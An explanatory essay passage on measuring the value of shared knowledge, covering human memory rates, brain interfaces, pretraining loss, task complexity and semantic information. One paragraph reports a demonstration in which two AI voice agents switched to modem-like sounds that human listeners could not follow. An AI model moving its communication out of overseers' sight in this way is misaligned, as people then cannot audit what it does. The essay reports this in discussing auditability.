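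*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof first came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five days later there was a 76,000-line version, about 220 times shorter. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked the result independently, confirmed the short version as well in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

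Both versions prove the hypothesis and save the receiver from searching for a proof. Neither gives any information in Shannon's sense to a reasoner with unlimited time, because the hypothesis already follows from the axioms of mathematics. The long version is certainly not worth 220 times as much as the short one, and if anything it is worth less. A person reading one line a second would need 21 hours for the short version and 197 days for the long one. Shortening the proof also took work, which someone who received only the long version would have to repeat.

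### Will cheaper computing erase the difference?

If a message is valuable because of the computation it saves, its value should fall as computing gets cheaper, while its number of bits stays the same. For example, the program *cuda-mpqs* factors RSA-100, a 100-digit number from the same list of challenges, in 51 seconds on a single GPU, so knowing its factors now saves less than a minute. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported that factoring a 232-digit number in 2009 took the equivalent of 2,000 years on one processor core. RSA-896 is much harder and took ten days.

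Better methods can reduce the computation needed even more abruptly. Shor's algorithm would make factoring fast on a large quantum computer, though nobody has built one yet. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a much faster factoring method for ordinary computers. Newsroom America reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented as of 30 November. If such a method exists, the factors were never as deep, by Bennett's definition, as people thought.

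The objection is right that "GPU-years saved" means little without a date and a description of the receiver, but it doesn't show that saved work will stop mattering. If the cost of computing halved every two years and factoring methods stayed the same, RSA-2048 would take about 70 years to become as cheap to factor as RSA-896 was in 2026. Developers also tend to train larger models as computing gets cheaper, so the newest weights can remain expensive to reproduce even as old ones become cheap. Copies that train together exchange their weight changes within moments of computing them, before the price of that computation can fall.

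## Would a faster channel help a human receiver?

Someone who receives a factor of RSA-896 can paste it into a program without remembering any of its digits. But people have to understand and remember most of what they learn from each other before they can use it. If understanding and remembering take longer than hearing the words, a faster channel would help little.

### How much people retain

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated how fast people store information. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. He used his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often multiple-choice,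 in which even a vague memory would help.

Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to see how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer took the difference between the two groups' scores as the amount remembered, converted it to bits and divided by the study time. He got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would store about 2.9 billion bits, or roughly 370 megabytes, in 70 years. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so a model with about 1.5 billion parameters could hold as much.

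People retained information from pictures at the same rate as from nonsense syllables, even though a picture delivers far more raw data. If the channel were the limit, they should have retained much more from the pictures, so the limit seems to be in the receiver.

Converting test scores to bits requires assumptions. For recognition tests, Landauer assumed that people store each picture as a random code, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). If someone has seen 1,000 pictures and kept a 10-bit code for each, about 62% of new pictures would match a stored code by chance and look familiar. With 14-bit codes, only 6% would. The error rate therefore indicates the code length, which Landauer estimated at 10 to 14 bits per item, enough to recognise a picture but far too little to describe it.

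Merkle thinks the lifetime total is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. People can also exceed 2 bits per second. The memory champions in Zheng and Meister's list reached up to 17.7 after training. Zheng and Meister also discuss an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he drew 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. They cite only one report of a much higher rate, about 100 bits per second. It concerns a single person in 1970, and they know of no later experiment that supports it.

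Two bits per second is about a twentieth of the 39 that speech delivers, and about a seventh of the 13 that Zheng and Meister calculate for following a talk. Part of each gap doesn't matter, because both speech figures include choices between equivalent wordings, which a listener can safely forget.

### What a child keeps of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi asked how many bits an English speaker has to learn about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated a learner's uncertainty before learning and subtracted the uncertainty that remained afterwards. For example, the words of a three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, so knowing the right grouping is worth 1 bit.

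| Kind of knowledge | What they counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 |
| word forms | 40,000 words, 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| word meanings | 40,000 words, 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| word frequencies | 40,000 words, 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| grammar | the right structure for 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Eighteen years contain about 568 million seconds, so the average rate is 0.022 bits per second, day and night. Speech at 39 bits per second could deliver that many bits in 89 hours.

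Almost all of the total comes from word meanings, which are also the hardest part to estimate. The 300 bits come from treating a meaning as a position in a space with 300 dimensions and assuming that learning it settles about one yes-or-no question in each. For their lower estimate, Mollica and Piantadosi assume instead that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. That takes about 554,000 bits, less than a twentieth as many. Under this assumption, pointing at a dog and saying "dog" would convey about 15 bits, because it rules out 39,999 other concepts.

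The 18-year average is a poor guide to how fast a person can learn. It covers only knowledge of the language, not anything that people said in it, and children mostly hear words they already know. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites estimates that a person has taken in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20. Dividing 12.5 million bits by that many words gives between 0.03 and 0.4 bits a word, compared with Hinton's 6. A child would probably learn the language somewhat sooner by hearing more of it, but a faster stream of words would still be mostly repetition.

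### Listening and reading faster

Experiments with sped-up recordings test the effect of a faster channel more directly. In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) showed students recorded lectures at different speeds and tested them straight afterwards and a week later. Students did almost as well at one and a half times or twice the normal speed as at normal speed, but they did worse at higher speeds.

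Students who learn nearly as much from a lecture at double speed retain nearly twice as much per second, so Landauer's rate can't be a fixed limit on memory. At an ordinary lecture pace, the speaker seems to limit how fast the listener learns. If that pace is the recommended 160 words a minute, the listener becomes the limit somewhere above 320 words a minute, or about 27 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method.

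Reading already uses some of this spare capacity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives 238 words a minute as the usual speed for non-fiction, about one and a half times the pace of a talk. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and think it unlikely that people can double or triple their reading speed and still understand a text as well. They recommend practice and a larger vocabulary, which improve the reader rather than the channel.

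A faster channel helps people, but only by a factor of about two. That is useful to a student with many recorded lectures, but it hardly changes a comparison in which machines are ahead by a factor of billions.

### The dispute over brain interfaces

A brain-computer interface is a device that records or stimulates brain activity and connects it to a computer. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, complains of a "bandwidth problem" in which people think faster than they can speak or type. According to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, he wants an interface that lets the brain communicate directly with a computer. Mijail Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, describes a group of wealthy investors who are betting on telepathic messaging and on merging human thought with AI.

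Zheng and Meister expect brains to communicate through such an interface at the same 10 bits per second, according to a summary of their work by Caltech, their university. Meister told Scientific American that it would be no faster for Musk than a telephone. The two researchers attribute the limit to thinking itself, which proceeds one thought at a time. A chess player can follow only one line of future moves at once, while the eyes and ears handle thousands of signals in parallel.

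The game of Twenty Questions suggests that people think slowly even when speaking or typing isn't what limits them. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player picked one of about a million things in a few seconds, which is 20 bits in that time, or at most 10 bits per second. The example is weaker than it looks because it counts only the item the player settled on, not any other candidates that came to mind.

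Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people are limited by how quickly they can make sense of data, so extra input would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain's capacity to interpret it also grew. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for interpreting them.

Bostrom sees a different problem with sending thoughts straight from one brain to another. Computers store data in standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, based on that person's experience. The sender therefore has to break a thought into symbols that both sides understand, as people already do with language. An interface could in principle do the translating, but Bostrom thinks building one would probably be as hard as building an AI with human-level abilities.

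That last objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2014, because AI systems are far more capable. Models with different weights have the same difficulty with formats, and a small trained connection overcame it for some pairs. But researchers could train that connection on as many examples as they liked, with complete access to both models' activations. Nobody has comparable data or access for two brains. Even with a perfect translator, Bostrom's first point would still hold, because the receiver would have to make sense of what arrived.

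Serruya, a neurologist, points out that people and bonobos have similar eyes, ears and hands, and vocal tracts that can make a similar range of sounds. He attributes the difference in what they can think to how their brains are organised internally, and concludes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." He would rather add a second system that has the same kinds of circuits as the brain and develops alongside it.

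The comparison shows that bandwidth isn't enough to produce human abilities. More bandwidth might still help someone who already has a human brain, just as books help people even though bonobos ignore them. Sped-up lectures are better evidence of whether it does, and they suggest a small gain.

*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* is Angle's reply to Zheng and Meister on behalf of Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in whether a faster channel would help. Angle concedes that if human behaviour really runs at 10 to 50 bits per second, more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking, and a modem from 1959 could transmit everything that a person decides to do.

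Angle defends fast interfaces on other grounds. A device may need to record the brain in great detail to extract a few bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate that contains only a few dozen bits. Controlling a body also takes more than 10 bits per second. He calculates that describing a person's posture 10 times a second, with 14 groups of joints each in one of 10 positions, takes about 465 bits per second.

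Angle disagrees most with Zheng and Meister about what patients need. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person who can speak should direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, and that a device for blind people could describe the scene in words. Angle agrees these would be useful but says many patients want to see and move again, not to have a machine narrate or act for them. He imagines a game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop for a picture of a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each decision conveys 1 bit, but a player who could only say "left" or "right" would miss the experience of playing.

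Restoring sight is a good argument for better implants, but it has almost nothing to do with sharing knowledge. Someone who regains their sight through a fast interface benefits greatly, but would still learn chemistry at the usual pace.

A Paradromics experiment has the same limitation as evidence. *SONIC* (2025) reports that an implant read more than 200 bits per second from the part of a sheep's brain that processes sound, which exceeds the information rate of human speech. The researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones, and a neural network identified the tones from the brain activity. The result measures how well the device reads signals arriving from the ear, not how much of the sequence the sheep noticed or remembered.

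People who can neither speak nor type are the clearest exception, because the channel is what limits them. An interface that ran at 10 bits per second would let them communicate at roughly the speed of an expert typist.

### Reading a model's internal states

Even with a brain implant, a person couldn't directly use the activations that AI models exchange. A single hidden state of 65,536 bits would take nearly two hours to absorb at 10 bits per second. Someone who memorised the numbers still would not know what they meant, because they make sense only together with the model's weights.

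People therefore need a translation of the activations. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, now has tools that turn some of them into text.

Translating a model's activations into words can give a person information that a copy of the model could work out from the same text. If a model gives "cancer" a probability of 40% but writes "anaemia", a translation that mentions cancer gives the doctor new information. Until a tool puts the activations into words, they contain hardly any usable information for the doctor, in Xu and colleagues' sense of the term.

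After that, the doctor reads at human speed. If a tool produces a 20-word explanation for each token of a 1,000-token answer, the explanations come to 20,000 words. Reading them at 238 words a minute takes 84 minutes, while reading the answer takes about three. A person or a program has to choose which explanations are worth reading, and for a busy system it will mostly have to be a program. The reader also can't compare an explanation with the activations it was translated from, and must rely on tests of how often the tool is right.

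The same difficulty arises when models communicate in something other than human language. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents talking in English discovered they were both AI systems and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar see no reason for machines to keep to a code paced for human listeners, but they accept that people would then find it harder to audit what the machines are doing.

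## What could be measured instead of bits per second?

Judging a message's value has already required several measures besides bits per second. Test scores showed whether a cache helped its receiver, and GPU-years showed why the factors of RSA-896 are valuable. They measure different things, and each can be misleading.

### The gain on new tasks

The most direct method is to test the receiver with and without the message. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task as a source of questions plus a rule for marking the answers. The score is the average mark over random questions from that source, and the receiver's gain is

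gain = score with the message − score without it

Subtracting the score with a mismatched message instead gives the pairing gain. The questions have to be new to the receiver, or memorised answers will look like a skill. This is easy to get wrong. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. The best score they could get from it was 58.4% after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and 82.8% after post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. But the post-training material included GSM8K's own practice problems, which could explain part of the difference.

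The gain can also mislead when the questions are new. Three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A message of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Like the update of 13 numbers that improved a Qwen model, the message presumably got Olmo3-32B to use arithmetic it had already learned. The gain measures the effect of the message, but it is a poor guide to how much the message contained.

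### Fewer surprises in new text

Another method needs no questions or marks, only new text for the receiver to predict. If a model gives each token *x*ₜ a probability based on the tokens before it, encoding the text takes

L = Σ log₂(1/*p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens))

bits. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, this is the least that someone would have to send to a person who has the same model. If a receiver needs 10,000 bits for a text before a message and 9,000 after it, the message was worth 1,000 bits on that text. Statisticians call L a description length. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

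AI companies use the loss to compare whole models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using it as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to 1.43 and 1.10 bits per token. The drop of a third of a bit per token is very small for such a difference in ability.

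Models can also improve with almost no change in the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then began to fall seven times faster. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer.

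Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply to Pachocki. Companies measure the loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what a model learns in that stage. In his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists GPT-4.5 with a better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but a worse index score, 137 against 149.

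Even if the loss were measured after all the training, description length would still give every bit the same value. A receiver who learns that an author writes "colour" and not "color" knows no more about the subject, but can save more bits over many pages than a receiver who learns the combination of a safe, which saves 20 bits once.

### The shortest message that is enough

A receiver often doesn't need a perfect copy. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average error, or distortion, at or below a chosen limit *D*:

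R(*D*) = min I(*S*; *Ŝ*), over all ways of producing copies with average distortion of at most *D*

Here *S* is the original and *Ŝ* is the copy. Reporting fair coin tosses without error takes 1 bit per toss. If the receiver can tolerate one wrong result in ten, 0.53 bits per toss is enough.

For knowledge, it makes more sense to set a limit on how badly the receiver may perform than on how much the copy may differ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this with what they call task complexity:

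C(*T*, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that gives a receiver with weights θ a score of at least δ on task *T*

The program can contain instructions, examples to train on, or the weights of an adapter. The researchers tried all three and kept the shortest program that reached each score. Instructions and a few examples in the prompt worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

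Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image. The last six points therefore took about 275 times as many bits as the rest of the score, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The number of bits needed also depends on what the receiver has already learned. After pretraining, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, but after post-training, going beyond 10,000 bits made little difference.

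No method can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, so all these figures are upper limits, and someone may yet find a shorter message that works equally well.

Task complexity also puts no limit on how long the program runs. A line or two of code that tries every possible divisor could in principle factor RSA-896 or RSA-2048, although it would never finish in practice. By this measure, the factors of either number are worth at most a few hundred bits to a receiver who wants them, and almost nothing to one who already has a factoring program.

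### The work a message saves

Counting time or computation fixes that problem:

work saved = work to reach a given performance alone − work to reach it with the message

The second term has to include the work of reading the message and learning from it. This measure correctly gives the factors of RSA-2048 a far higher value than those of RSA-896.

The work a message saves its receiver fails as a measure for arbitrary facts. No amount of thinking or computing will produce a stranger's date of birth, so the work saved is infinite whether the message contains one such date or a million. If the receiver could look the dates up, the work saved would be finite, but it would depend on how good the nearest archive is.

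This measure also gives a high value to work that nobody wants done. Suppose a program scrambles a number, then scrambles the result, and so on for a trillion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines don't help, and the run takes a fast processor about a day. Sending someone the final number saves them a day of computing, but the number is useless.

People are harder to assess than machines because nobody can observe how long a particular mathematician would have stayed stuck without a hint. An experiment could compare a group that gets the hint with one that doesn't, but on hard problems some people in the second group might never finish.

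### Scrambling what a system knows

All the measures so far depend on a test or goal that somebody chose. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, wanted a definition based on the system itself. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), they count information as meaningful if it helps a system to go on existing. They call this semantic information, and their procedure has four steps:

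1. Let the system and its surroundings run for a set time and measure the system's viability, which is how well it has maintained itself. They use the entropy of the system's possible states with a minus sign, because living things stay in a narrow range of states and dead ones decay into many.
2. Run it again after pairing each system with random surroundings instead of its own, so that whatever it knows no longer fits.
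3. Take the difference in viability as the value of the information.
4. Look for the partial scrambling that destroys the most information without changing the viability. The bits that remain are the semantic information.

One alternative is to measure only semantic information, which is information that affects survival. If an animal has 1 bit about which of two places has food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival, only the 1 bit is semantic. A bird that has hidden food for the winter would be in trouble if it were moved to a strange forest, because knowing where it hid the food would no longer help it. Rocks moved to different fields crumble no sooner than before, so their information about their surroundings has almost no value.

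In a small model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, within reach or at the far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, for an entropy of 1.37 bits, so about 59% of the agent's information is semantic.

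Information can also have negative value, as in a version where the agent moves away from food. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, a 2023 application of the theory, gradually adds noise to a forager's sensor. Above a critical level of noise, the forager's expected lifetime drops sharply.

Researchers who shuffle caches among questions do much the same thing as in the second step, but they measure a test score instead of survival. Survival is a poor measure of most knowledge. Knowing where to find food might help a mathematician stay alive, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis won't. A weights file on a disk, like the rock, lasts equally long whether or not it contains any knowledge.

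Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for other definitions of viability. They acknowledge that the researcher chooses the boundary between system and surroundings, the period of time and the starting probabilities. They suggest making those choices less subjective by picking the ones that give the largest value, but the researcher still has to choose to use that rule.

### Attempts to measure meaning itself

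An older approach starts from logic. Bar-Hillel and Carnap (1953), in *Semantic Information*, measured a statement's content by the possibilities it excludes. If *m*(*s*) is the total probability of all the possible situations in which statement *s* is true, its information is

inf(*s*) = log₂(1/*m*(*s*))

Suppose a patient may or may not have anaemia and may or may not have a fever, and all four combinations are equally likely. "She has anaemia" leaves two combinations and carries 1 bit, while "She has anaemia and a fever" leaves one and carries 2 bits. "She has anaemia and she doesn't" leaves none, so it carries infinite information.

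Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted that a contradiction carries the most information. In their sense, information need not be true, and a contradiction asserts too much to be true. The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to remove this paradox with a measure based on a statement's distance from the truth, but Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi didn't succeed. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, think the paradox arises only under certain assumptions, including that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing.

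Ordinary falsehoods are the bigger problem for sharing knowledge. A wrong diagnosis can exclude as many possibilities as the right one. The formula is still used, for example in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (2026), which is about future mobile networks.

Bo Bai, an information theorist at Huawei, proposes a theory for language models in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025). He starts from three problems that Warren Weaver, Shannon's co-author, distinguished in 1949: whether symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects conduct as intended. Shannon dealt only with accuracy. Bai hopes to reach the other two by treating a model as a channel from prompt to reply. He defines its semantic information capacity as

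C(*W*) = max I(prompt → reply), over all mixes of prompts whose replies have an average quality of at least *W*

The quality is a score from a reward model, a program trained to judge replies as people would. The term I(prompt → reply) is directed information. It is the total number of bits of uncertainty the prompt removes about each token of the reply, given the tokens already written.

Because the whole prompt comes before the reply, that sum equals the ordinary mutual information between the two. Bai's capacity is therefore Shannon's channel capacity with a condition on quality, and only the reward model can account for meaning. If a user asks a model to repeat 1,000 random digits and it does so perfectly, the reply gets full marks and carries about 3,300 bits from the prompt, but nobody has learned anything.

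### Four messages compared

Four messages from earlier examples show how much the choice of measure matters:

- A colleague tells a mathematician which of 16 equally promising approaches will prove a theorem.
- A model receives the details of a million invented people.
- A machine with no model receives all the weights of one with 7 billion parameters.
- A copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters receives the cache of a 1,000-token report it has already read.

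| Measure | Hint | Biographies | Weights | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the message in bits | 4 | 47.6 million | 112 billion | 229 million |
| Gain on a matching test, in points | 94 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 0 |
| Bits saved on new text | 4 | 47.6 million | about 900 million | 0 |
| Fewest bits that are enough | 4 | 47.6 million | unknown, at most 112 billion | 0 |
| Time saved | 7.5 days | unlimited | 2.7 years | 3 milliseconds |

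The lengths of the hint and the biographies assume perfect compression. The hint raises the chance of starting with the right approach from 1 in 16 to certainty. The biographies raise the chance of naming a person's university from 1 in 300 to near certainty, if the model learns them well. The gain for the weights comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, whose best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with an untrained Olmo3-7B and 67.6% with the pretrained one.

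The measure of bits saved uses the mathematician's finished proof as the new text in the first case and a new biography of each person in the next two. The biographies come to 72 million tokens, at 72 tokens each. A machine with no model needs about 17 bits per token and a good model needs about 4, so the weights save about 13 bits per token. The total saved by the weights keeps growing with the amount of text, while the biographies can save their 47.6 million bits only once.

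The hint saves 7.5 days if each approach takes a day to test and the mathematician would otherwise try them in random order. The time for the weights is for someone who already has the training data and the recipe and uses one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same chip could recompute the cache in about 3 milliseconds.

The cache is the second-longest message but ranks last on every other measure. The order of the other three depends on the measure. By gain, the order is biographies, hint, weights. By bits saved, and probably by the fewest bits needed, it is weights, biographies, hint. By time saved, it is biographies, weights, hint.

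A whole model ranks below a single hint on gain because the three tests differ in difficulty, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on another. If all the receivers took the same general exam, the hint and the biographies would add almost nothing, and the model's weights would come first by a wide margin.

### Why the receiver and the purpose always matter

The figures in the table, except the lengths, would change with a different receiver, even if the message and link speed stayed the same. A machine that already had the weights, for example, would gain nothing from receiving them.

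Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a task. Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure that doesn't need one but still depends on the learner's computing power. Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace the task with survival, which is itself a purpose.

The capacity to share knowledge is therefore a property of a sender, a receiver and a purpose as well as of a channel. For a given sender, receiver and task, it could be written as

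K(*t*) = the largest gain on the task from any message that the sender can produce and the channel can carry in *t* seconds

A channel's speed matters only because it limits which messages can arrive in time. For Olmo3-32B and school maths, a faster channel stops helping once about 1.2 million bits can be delivered in time, at least with the messages tried so far. For a million biographies, more speed helps until they can all arrive.
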